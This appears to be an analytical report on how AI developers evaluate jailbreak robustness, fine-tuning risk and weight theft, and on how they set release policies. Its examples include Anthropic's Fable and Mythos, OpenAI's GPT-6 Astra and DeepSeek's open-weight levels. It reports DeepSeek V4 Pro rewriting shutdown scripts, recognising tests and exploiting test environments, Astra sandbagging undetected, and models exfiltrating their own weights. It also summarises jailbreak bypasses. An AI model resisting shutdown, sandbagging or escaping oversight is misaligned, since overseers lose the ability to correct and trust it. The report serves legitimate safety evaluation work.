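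The researchers kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in a trial, then favored those that most of the models had handled safely, so these rates don't describe harmful requests in general.

The rates also don't show the worst that a one-prompt attacker could do, because they average over eleven attacks. Role-play attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, while several other kinds succeeded less than 15%. A real attacker would choose the better method and could also try several versions of it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that even the best single version of an attack failed on some requests that other versions got answered.

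The automated judge is another source of doubt. When Maple and colleagues checked it against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of replies in the full benchmark, however few were unsafe. It flagged 18.65%, so its error rates in the main test must have been different, and they are unknown. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise and withhold results for each model by type of harm.

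The benchmark can still show that a model is easy to jailbreak. All eight models are open-weight, and a prompt that works through a website also works on a downloaded copy. A good score shows resistance only to the attacker that Maple and colleagues describe, not to someone who fine-tunes the model.

### A prompt-only attacker and downloadable models

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, ran seven small open-weight models on local hardware. They assume an attacker who can't see the weights and reaches the model only through an API. They consider this realistic for open-weight models that someone else hosts, and it is realistic for a company's chatbot built on Llama. But the same attacker could download any of the seven models, so the results can't support a safety claim about publishing their weights.

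The difference matters most for the defenses, because only a host has reason to run them. In one, the host adds an instruction telling the model to refuse harmful requests however the user frames them. This reduced successful attacks from 10 to 2 out of 20 on Mistral-7B, and from 9 to 1 out of 20 on Llama-3.1-8B. The results are encouraging for a host, though the samples are tiny.

Niloy and Rahaman describe an attacker who can make repeated attempts, but they ran each of 250 prompts only once on each model, so the success rates they report are probably lower than that attacker would achieve.

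Niloy and Rahaman's results show why a scope statement should name the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded. Their first judge counted an attack as successful unless the reply was very short or contained a standard refusal phrase, and it put the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B at 40.8%. A second judge, which checked the start of each reply for harmful content, put it at 18.4%. The first judge had missed 49 of the model's refusals because they contained curly apostrophes. Niloy and Rahaman report both results but treat the second as provisional because they haven't yet checked that judge against human labels.

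### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published on November 26, 2026, tested the model with black-box access through an API, both with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, commissioned the assessment. Concordia, which works on AI safety in China, agreed its fee in advance and gave DeepSeek no say over the findings.

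Concordia AI tested the model for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, and found it weaker than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. Concordia AI was most concerned about misuse for cyberattacks and some biological tasks. The model could help find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

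Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of harm, under jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses. Guardrails improved robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. Concordia's summary doesn't pair the drops and gains by type of harm, so subtracting the gains from the drops would not show how much protection is missing.

In a test with no attacker, guardrails also reduced how often the model resisted being shut down. It rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

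Concordia advises caution about such results. The model often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested, particularly on benchmarks for shutdown resistance and misaligned behavior by agents. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in real use, so the true rates could be higher or lower than 40% and 12%. The model also showed some tendency to search for answers or exploit flaws in the test environment instead of solving problems normally. That could make it look more capable than it is, although the evaluators found few actual shortcuts.

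### An unguarded model is still unmodified

Testing "without guardrails" removes only the protections around the model, though the phrase can suggest a test of what someone could do with the weights. Hurel and colleagues make a related distinction between jailbreaking, which leaves the model unchanged, and manipulation, which changes it for everyone who uses it afterwards.

| State of the model | External guardrails | Refusal training | Who can use it |
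|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | Running | Intact | Customers of a host that runs guardrails |
| Unguarded | None | Intact | Customers of other hosts, and anyone who runs the download as it is |
| Modified | None | Weakened or gone | Anyone who fine-tunes the download or gets a fine-tuned copy |

Concordia tested the first two states. In its summary, it warns about open-weight settings with no external guardrails but doesn't mention testing fine-tuned or otherwise altered weights. The TAMPERBENCH results give little reason to expect this model's refusals to survive such changes.

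Fine-tuning could also affect the capability findings. Concordia checked its logs for refusals that might have lowered the capability scores, but this check doesn't show how much fine-tuning and better tools would raise them. For gpt-oss, that increase differed greatly between biology and hacking.

The weights had been on Hugging Face since August 13, according to NVIDIA (2026), so Concordia did not need DeepSeek's permission to alter them. Cost may have been the obstacle, in which case DeepSeek could have supplied a version without refusals or paid for a fine-tuning test as part of the commission.

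The assessment is good evidence that guardrails make a hosted copy harder to jailbreak. It is also strong evidence against relying on the released model's refusals, because people who download the weights can use the same jailbreaks.

### Different results from the same kind of access

FAR.AI tested an earlier version of DeepSeek V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official API in May 2026. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine report that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism. Under attack, it complied 98% to 100% of the time in every area while keeping nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Each attack took at most about two and a half hours of work.

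Maple and colleagues also tested a model they list as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and got almost the opposite result. The model gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain requests. They suggest that it may have recognized the jailbreaks or failed to understand the disguised requests, or that the judge may have misread the replies.

Both groups used black-box access, so the attacker's access can't explain much of the difference between their results. Struppek and colleagues looked for attacks that worked on this model, while MLCommons averaged over attacks that it had tuned on other models. The two groups also used different requests and judges, and possibly different versions of the model. The FAR.AI result is much more informative about what a determined attacker could get, because such an attacker needs only one reliable method.

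FAR.AI's May figures still apply to copies of the earlier version that people have already downloaded. They don't measure the safety of the August version, which Concordia found to be substantially safer.

### What a scope statement should contain

A reader can match a result to an attacker if the evaluator states:

- the exact version of the model, who hosted it, and which guardrails and tools were running
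- whether the testers changed the weights and, if so, with what data and how much training
- every operation the testers could perform, including which inputs they controlled and whether they saw token probabilities
- their skill, time, queries and computing budget, and how many versions of each attack they tried
- what counted as harm, who or what judged it, and how often the judge disagreed with people
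- whether the model showed signs of recognizing the test
- which attacks the testers left out, and the strongest attacker the result covers

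## What developers of closed models claim and how they release

Developers of closed models describe their defenses against prompt attacks in some detail, but they say little about customers who fine-tune the models and are often vague about which thieves their security is meant to stop. Yet every safeguard claim about a hosted model depends on attackers not having the weights, since filters protect only the copies that the provider runs. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a powerful model with tighter limits for the public than for vetted users. Those decisions mostly fit what the companies claimed about prompt access, but outsiders have much less evidence for judging the claims about theft.

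### What the three companies claim

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set capability thresholds and describe the protections a model needs once it crosses them. For each new model, the company also publishes a system card or similar document reporting its tests and conclusions.

The table draws on Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. Anthropic's entry on theft comes from the May 2025 version of its policy.

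| Company | Attackers with only prompts | Customers who fine-tune | Thieves of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" | No separate claim in the card's summary of misuse risks | Covers criminal groups, but not states that target the company |
| OpenAI | Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol | Silent | Lists encryption and isolation, but names no class of thief |
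| Google DeepMind | Requires a safety case before general release | No separate standard | Recommends a security level for each capability threshold |

OpenAI's claim about prompts means that H is lower for Astra than for Sol, but the claim that matters for safety is that H is below T. A developer could truthfully make the same comparison for a model that is easy to jailbreak if the previous model was even easier. Astra is probably much harder to jailbreak than that, because FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak of Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. OpenAI also checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked and ran new automated attacks, but the overview doesn't include the budget an attacker would need.

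Anthropic's claim depends on its own scale for rating jailbreaks and on how hard the testers looked for them. For both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic makes a safeguard claim about known biological weapons and a capability claim about novel ones. The capability claim depends on where the threshold is set, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes. "Below the threshold" results from two cards are therefore comparable only if both cards used the same threshold.

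When OpenAI's researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model might be underperforming on purpose. This doesn't affect OpenAI's position on hacking, because the company already treats Astra as dangerous in that area.

FAR.AI estimated that Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for under $300. That would be strong evidence against a claim by Google that the model's safeguards prevent misuse, but it would not refute a claim that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

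A developer's failure to mention fine-tuning may be harmless if customers can't fine-tune the model. But the developer could say so in one sentence, and readers would then know that the prompt results cover every customer. This omission will matter less for OpenAI's models once the company closes self-serve fine-tuning.

### What a claim about theft must specify

A closed developer has to count possible theft as well as misuse of its service:

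> expected harm = H_hosted + p × H_stolen

H_hosted is the expected harm from people who use the service, H_stolen is the expected harm if someone steals the weights, and p is the probability of theft. To keep the total below a threshold T, the developer needs:

> p < (T − H_hosted) / H_stolen

Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 10, H_hosted is 4 and H_stolen is 300. Then p has to be below 2%. Better filters that halve H_hosted raise this limit only to about 2.7%. If the chance of theft is 1% each year, independently of other years, the chance over five years is almost 5%, which is above both limits. Old weights lose some of their value to thieves as other models catch up, so a real calculation would let H_stolen fall over time.

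The probability that a model's weights are stolen depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, sorts attackers' operations into five classes by *operational capacity* (OC) and defines five matching *security levels* (SL). A company at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
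|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One capable person, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure for attacks |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, but no access to the company |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover |
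| OC5 | 1,000 people, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each attacker class sets a budget B for theft, much as the novice with $30,000 does for misuse of a hosted assistant. Developers who make a claim about theft should also say whether it covers employees and which copies of the weights it covers. Anthropic sells Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so it matters whose machines hold the weights and who secures them. A clear security level isn't enough to determine p, which also depends on how many groups of each class attempt theft.

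### What the developers say their security meets

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels. It recommends security around SL2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. These recommendations don't establish what security Google has achieved. SL2 also seems low for models that could help with weapons, since it is designed to stop one person with $10,000.

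The EU's Code of Practice, which all three companies have signed, calls for more. Its description of an outside thief almost matches RAND's OC3 attacker category.

In May 2025, Anthropic said its stronger security standard should protect against criminal groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that target the company specifically. Anthropic did not use RAND's numbers, but the attackers it included correspond roughly to OC3 and below.

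The exclusions matter more as models improve. Anthropic wrote in its June launch announcement, quoted by CyberScoop, that the uplift from Mythos-level capabilities is "valuable to many adversaries". Foreign intelligence services would be among the most interested, and the 2025 standard did not cover theft by that kind of attacker. A developer could therefore meet its own standard while p remained high for the attackers who would gain most.

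OpenAI reports stricter isolation and *checkpoint encryption* for Astra. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and encrypting it makes a stolen file useless without the key. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an attacker who controls the server may still be able to take them. OpenAI doesn't say in its overview whether it expects these measures to stop a criminal gang or a government.

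A model may also copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. Anthropic discusses model weight security in the part of its August report about misaligned models, alongside the isolated environments it uses for training and testing. Security that stops a model from copying itself out may also stop some human thieves, but a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

Companies have a good reason to keep security details private, since publishing them could help attackers. Outside evaluators with access inside the company could check those details without publishing them. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. It is unclear whether any of them will test how hard the weights are to steal.

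### Mythos for selected organizations

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, a program for securing software. Axios reports that the company considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Restricting access matched Anthropic's claim that it could not defend the model against the public. The program had grown to about 200 organizations by June.

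Less than three months after the April announcement, Anthropic released two configurations of a newer model. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic said its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release".

That was a quick change, but there is evidence that the safeguards had really improved. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the problem. It also gave the filters a wide *safety margin*, which means they block many requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. The bounty and the automated tests supported a claim about most attackers who have only prompt access, though not about every expert, and the release was consistent with a claim of that strength.

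After the launch, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5, in contrast to Mythos 5, "provides no such unique offensive capabilities". This is a safeguard claim about prompt access, since the two products have the same weights and Anthropic gives Fable's safeguards as the reason for the difference. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would have Mythos, so a reader who took the statement as a claim about the model's capabilities would badly underestimate the risk of theft.

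Some results carry over from one configuration to the other. Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5 behaved in misaligned ways, such as deceiving users, and expected Fable 5 to behave similarly because the underlying model is the same. That expectation is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights. But resistance to misuse comes largely from the filters, so it has to be tested separately for each configuration.

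### The June bypass and the Fable models that followed

Amazon researchers found the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

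Whether the bypass refuted Anthropic's claim depends on how H is defined. If H is the share of prohibited cyber requests that get an answer, the safeguards failed. But H could also mean the help an attacker gets beyond what other models provide, and the outputs in the report gave close to none. Anthropic's comparison supports this second reading, though it can't show that more skilled attackers would have gained as little from the same technique. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had a strong interest in the result.

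Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding. A different technique might be blocked less often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Fable 5.1 blocks the same kinds of risky exchange as Fable 5 but allows some vulnerability discovery in source code, which is close to what the Amazon researchers needed a bypass to get. This change fits Anthropic's argument that such help adds little, but it also means that jailbreak rates for the two versions measure slightly different things.

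In September Anthropic made Claude Opus 5.5 generally available. It matched or beat Mythos 5.1, a model restricted to approved organizations, on every cyber test in its card. The release is consistent with the split between Fable and Mythos because Anthropic restricts access without strong filters, and it considers Opus 5.5's filters about as robust as Fable 5.1's. However, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. The claim about the public therefore depends heavily on the filters. Anthropic responded sensibly by temporarily widening the filters' safety margin.

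Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November with the same division. Organizations apply for Mythos through separate programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic lists the same price for both models, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so approved customers don't pay more per token for weaker restrictions.

A commercial motive is more plausible for another of Fable's restrictions, which limits help with developing frontier language models. Blocking this work could slow dangerous development elsewhere, but it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. According to the change log in Anthropic's card for Fable 5, these safeguards are "no longer different in nature" from the model's others. The commercial benefit doesn't make the safety reason false, but this restriction is weaker evidence of Anthropic's caution than one that only loses it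 customers.

### OpenAI's version of vetted access

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, one step above "High". With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI gave different users different levels of access. In a post before the launch, it said advanced cybersecurity work would be available first to a group of testers, and later to more people working on defense through a program called Daybreak Blue. The company argues that such models should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them. It also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

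This gives Astra at least three effective boundaries, one each for vetted, ordinary and flagged users. A claim such as "Astra is more robust to jailbreaks" is therefore incomplete without identifying which of these users the testers represented. The stricter boundary for flagged users works only if they can't open a new account.

The broad release matches the claim about prompts if the safeguards keep the advanced abilities from ordinary users. OpenAI's tests make that plausible, but its overview gives no success rate or attacker budget to confirm it. It is harder to say whether the release met the company's standard for preventing theft. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level. OpenAI added controls for Astra, but the overview doesn't name the attacker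 they are meant to stop, so readers can't tell how strong the controls are meant to be.

Soon after the release, on September 29, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about Dots, always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works continuously can give an attacker different opportunities than a chat window does. The original jailbreak results therefore don't automatically cover Dots, and OpenAI was right to update the card.

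### What identity checks add

Vetting changes which safety claim has to be true for each group.

| Group | Main protections | What the safety claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Refusals, filters and bans | Attackers can't get much past the safeguards |
| Approved organizations | Vetting, monitoring and fewer filters | Few attackers get approved or take over an account |
| Thieves | Security around the weights | Attackers can't steal a copy |

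For approved organizations, a jailbreak rate matters less because the user may not need a jailbreak. Take an illustrative group of N attackers, each of whom would cause one unit of expected harm with the public version and r units with the vetted one. If k of them get approved and the rest use the public version, the expected harm is:

> N + k(r − 1)

With ten attackers and r = 20, approving one attacker raises the total from 10 to 29, even if the checks catch the other nine. Real checks probably do better than this, because many attackers won't apply if they have to give their names. But vetting that catches 90% of attackers may not be good enough for a far more dangerous version.

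Honest organizations can also lose control of their accounts. If each of 200 organizations independently had a 0.5% chance a year of losing its account to an attacker, the chance of at least one takeover in a year would be about 63%. These rates are invented to illustrate why approval can't be the only protection. The provider can still see what the attacker does and close the account.

A provider can know which organization a customer is without knowing which person is using the model. The June export controls required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Any claim that a model is safe because only certain people can use it depends on the provider being able to tell those people from everyone else.

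Anthropic also restored access in an order that fits the difference between the claims. After the government's approval on June 26, it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations before Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Mythos had weaker filters than Fable, but its safety claim depended on who the users were, so the bypass of Fable's filters had little bearing on it.

Under Anthropic's August update, Fable's classifier still sends biology questions with both helpful and harmful uses to a weaker model. If vetted professionals can get those answers through an approved program, the public version also benefits, because the company has less reason to loosen its filters for them.

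### The November 2026 pause

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted by Johnson.

This decision concerns prompt access, because classifiers protect the model from people who use the service. Anthropic concluded that the classifiers weren't good enough for the next group of models, which doesn't imply that they were inadequate for Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier. If a new model doubles the average harm from a successful serious misuse attempt, the classifiers have to halve the share of attempts that succeed to keep the total harm constant, assuming the number of attempts stays the same. Classifiers that were good enough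 for one model can therefore be too weak for the next, even if they block the same share of attempts.

The same essay announced two other decisions that are easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to "improve the security guarding its model weights", according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It had also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

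The three decisions deal with different risks. Pausing a release does not stop anyone from stealing existing weights. Delaying pretraining does help, because it gives the company time to improve its security before it creates a more valuable target. The unreleased models still need protection in the meantime. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic has already tightened its internal security to make its models harder to steal.

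Of these cases, the pause is the clearest match between a claim and a release decision since April. Anthropic judged that it could not make the safeguard claim and held the models back. Amodei said no specific incident prompted the training delay, and he described the company's delays to releases and internal use as costly.

Caution may also have had commercial benefits. Anthropic had gone public on November 19, and Nolan reports that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the essay appeared. The company was also facing criticism from safety researchers, including some former allies, and a coalition had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit staff and sometimes affect customers and media coverage, and that this pushes competitors to copy them. One day's share price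 is poor evidence of motive, particularly when the announcement covered several decisions. But if investors reward caution, the pause cost Anthropic less than its lost sales suggest.

The decision to resume will be a better test, because Anthropic will be judging its own filters while it has a model to sell. It could make that judgment easier to check by stating in advance how many hours, queries and accounts an expert should need to find a universal jailbreak, and by letting its embedded evaluators measure the actual numbers.

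## What developers of open-weight models claim and how they release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't repair or withdraw the copies people download, so it has to judge before release what attackers could do with the model after changing it. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published its first written conditions for withholding a model's weights. They sensibly separate the decision to host a model from the decision to publish it. But according to press accounts, DeepSeek removes only the filters around the model when testing it, and a release becomes easier to approve whenever another company publishes a stronger model.

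### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek's 12-page document summarizes how the company manages *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms. It covers both downloadable weights and the service DeepSeek runs through its website and API. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), each channel needs separate approval, so permission to host a model doesn't extend to publishing its weights. This is consistent with the carry-down rule.

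The policy covers four domains of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological risks, such as making weapons easier to design, obtain or use
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model

According to the Beijing News report *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), DeepSeek's testers must determine in each domain what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the mitigations available in the release channel can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it repeats the tests with its service-level safeguards switched off.

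DeepSeek then assigns the model a level from L1 to L3 by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with *frontier models*, the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek sets the level separately for each domain rather than from overall benchmark rankings. This is a good choice because a model that is mediocre overall could still be among the best at biology.

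| Level | The model's abilities in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below frontier models | A red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and approval from an ethics committee |
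| L3 | At or above frontier models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, an internal record of that margin, and approval from the ethics committee |

The most detailed press account of these conditions is *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx. It lists tests without guardrails as a condition for L2, while TechNode reports that every model DeepSeek plans to publish must undergo them. TechNode's version is more plausible, since DeepSeek would need such tests to know what a downloadable model can do, whatever its level.

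A *red line* is a limit on risk that the company will not cross. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework published by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has five kinds of red line across the four domains. The framework describes each risk by the environment where people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that makes the harm possible, which together cover much of what a threat model needs. If DeepSeek published its red lines with the attacker's access and budget specified, each could serve as the threshold in a complete safety claim.

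DeepSeek does not release a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技). Its options include pausing the release, switching to another version of the model and removing dangerous capabilities.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the company can invite outside experts. The policy also requires safety evaluation teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases. That should make the test results more trustworthy, but some committee members will be judging products their own teams built. The Yicai reporter 刘 (2026) doubts in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*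 that companies will always follow rules they wrote themselves, particularly when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

### The policy's uncertain status

The policy summary may no longer be in force. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), reports that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by December 4, the day after its publication. Guancha gives no reason for the removal and relies on copies saved by social media users. ChinaTechNews described the policy a day later without mentioning the removal, and there seem to be no further reports on the file's status.

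DeepSeek may be revising the document, or may have published it too early. The saved copies are still good evidence of the conditions the company was considering, but weaker evidence that it will apply them to its next model.

### Removing guardrails and changing weights

Testing a downloadable model without its external filters is much better than testing only the hosted service. But the press accounts mention no test of a fine-tuned version. Unless the full policy requires one, DeepSeek could approve a release after testing only the unmodified weights.

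Skipping that test could also put a model at the wrong level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepSeek's new model can solve 60% of a set of hard biology problems but refuses 70% of the set, while the strongest existing open-weight model can solve 40% and refuses 25%. If each model refuses the problems it can solve as often as those it can't, the new model scores 18% (0.3 × 60%) and the existing one scores 30% (0.75 × 40%), so the new model appears to be L1. Once an attacker removes the refusals from both models, the scores are 60% and 40%, and the new model belongs at L2 or L3.

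In this example, training the new model to refuse more often would lower its apparent level without making it less capable. A developer could avoid this by removing refusals from both models before comparing them. DeepSeek's testers are supposed to measure what a model can do separately from what it is inclined to do, so they may already work around refusals, but the press accounts don't explain how.

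Honest users who run DeepSeek's model as published may be safer if it has no tendency to deceive them or resist shutdown. But an attacker who wants help with a weapon can train the model to provide it, so a finding that the released version is disinclined to help is weak support for publishing the weights.

DeepSeek's mitigations for L2 models are meant to favor measures that still work after release. Filters and account bans don't, because they stay on DeepSeek's servers. Filtering the training data is more likely to. DeepSeek's policy includes strict cleaning and filtering of this data, but it is unclear from the press accounts whether the company removes documents on dangerous subjects or mainly poor-quality text. The data-filtering experiments described earlier give some reason to expect that removing specialized biology would make the knowledge harder to restore, but not that it would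 stop a well-resourced attacker.

DeepSeek also relies on licenses and terms of use that cover the risks in its policy. A license can deter a company that worries about being sued, but not someone planning a serious crime. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT license, which allows people to use and modify them for almost any purpose, so it is unclear how such terms fit with the company's usual practice.

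A phased release could help if DeepSeek hosted the model for several months and fixed problems before publishing the weights. Hosting would give the company evidence about how people misuse the model through prompts, but little about what attackers could do by retraining it, so DeepSeek would still need to test that itself. The policy requires the company only to consider a phased release.

After releasing a model, DeepSeek monitors news reports and research about it and accepts reports of problems. DeepSeek can use this information to improve the next model, but it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

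### What an internally recorded safety margin means

An L3 model can still qualify for publication if DeepSeek records a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and that it doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models. Outsiders may therefore know that a margin exists but not how large it is.

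Even the size of the margin wouldn't be enough without a description of the test, because the margin has to be larger than any increase an attacker could make to the tested model's score. For example, with a red line of 60 and a measured score of 45, DeepSeek would have a margin of 15 points. If the testers had left the model's weights unchanged, an attacker might add 20 points by removing refusals and training it further, and would cross the red line. If the testers had already done that training, a better attacker might add only four points and reach 49, well below the red line.

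There are reasonable arguments for leaving some of this to expert judgment. No benchmark measures whether a novice could build a weapon, and a precise number could make a poor test look more reliable than it is. OpenAI's "High" threshold isn't numerical either, but the company published the modified gpt-oss's results next to those of other models, so readers could judge the margin.

DeepSeek plans to publish some of its reasoning. Each model card is supposed to say that the company assessed the model under the policy, list the domains covered, summarize the results, including those from outside evaluators, and give the main conclusions and the reasons for release. For readers to check an L3 decision, the card would also need to include the size of the margin, the changes the testers made to the weights, and their estimate of how much a better attacker could gain. DeepSeek could publish all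 of this without giving instructions for an attack.

If the analysis does not find a safety margin, DeepSeek can keep the weights private and offer the model through its own service. It would then face the same problems as developers of closed models, including the risk of theft. The policy includes security measures against theft and unauthorized access, but the press accounts don't specify what kind of thief these measures are meant to stop.

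### What happens to L1 as open models improve

The L1 boundary moves whenever someone releases a stronger open-weight model. Suppose the red line in some domain is 60 and the best open-weight model scores 40. A new DeepSeek model that scores 62 would be L2 if frontier models score higher, so it would need a red-line analysis and should fail it. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 65, the DeepSeek model becomes L1 and needs only the standard assessment, even though its score is still above the red line.

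DeepSeek could defend the result by arguing that its model adds little marginal risk, but that argument is weaker if its model runs on ordinary hardware and the 65-point model needs a data center.

The L1 rule is still stricter than one that lets any developer publish a model slightly better than its rivals'. An L1 model must be weaker than the best open-weight model in each domain, so publishing it can't raise the best score. In the earlier example of seven developers who each add three points, each model would have been at least L2 and would have needed a red-line analysis. If every developer followed DeepSeek's rules and judged the red lines correctly, open-weight models would not cross those lines through a series of small improvements.

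However, the policy applies only to DeepSeek, so a single competitor with looser standards can raise the best score and move DeepSeek's next model down to L1. DeepSeek does record a release's *cumulative contribution* to each risk, along with its marginal contribution, severity, likelihood and uncertainty. Depending on how the company uses that record, it might notice that a series of small additions has become dangerous. A simpler solution would be to require a red-line analysis for every model that scores near or above the red line, whatever its level.

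### Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4

Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on December 1, two days before DeepSeek published its policy. Amazon (2026) presents it as a fast, inexpensive model for software engineering and for agents that carry out long tasks. Customers can run it on their own hardware or customize it with their own data.

A customer who customizes Ergo changes its weights and may weaken its refusals by accident. Tests that only send prompts to the original model would therefore miss the changes made by many of the honest customers Amazon is pitching to, and by attackers who retrain the model on purpose. The same applies to the other open-weight models in Amazon's comparison, which include Kimi K3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4. A model card for any of them should state whether testers only sent prompts, switched off external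 filters or changed the weights.

Amazon's benchmark results measure coding, science and office work, so they can't settle that question. But they show how DeepSeek's levels might work with current models. The table applies the levels to Ergo as if each benchmark were a risk domain.

| Benchmark | Best other open-weight model | Ergo | Best closed model | Ergo's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9 | 74.2 | Claude Fable 5.2, 75.2 | L1 |
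| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | GLM 5.3, 30.2 | 31.5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 69.9 | L2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63.3 | 46.2 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 65.2 | L1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 35.7 | 21.3 | Claude Fable 5.2, 70.2 | L1 |
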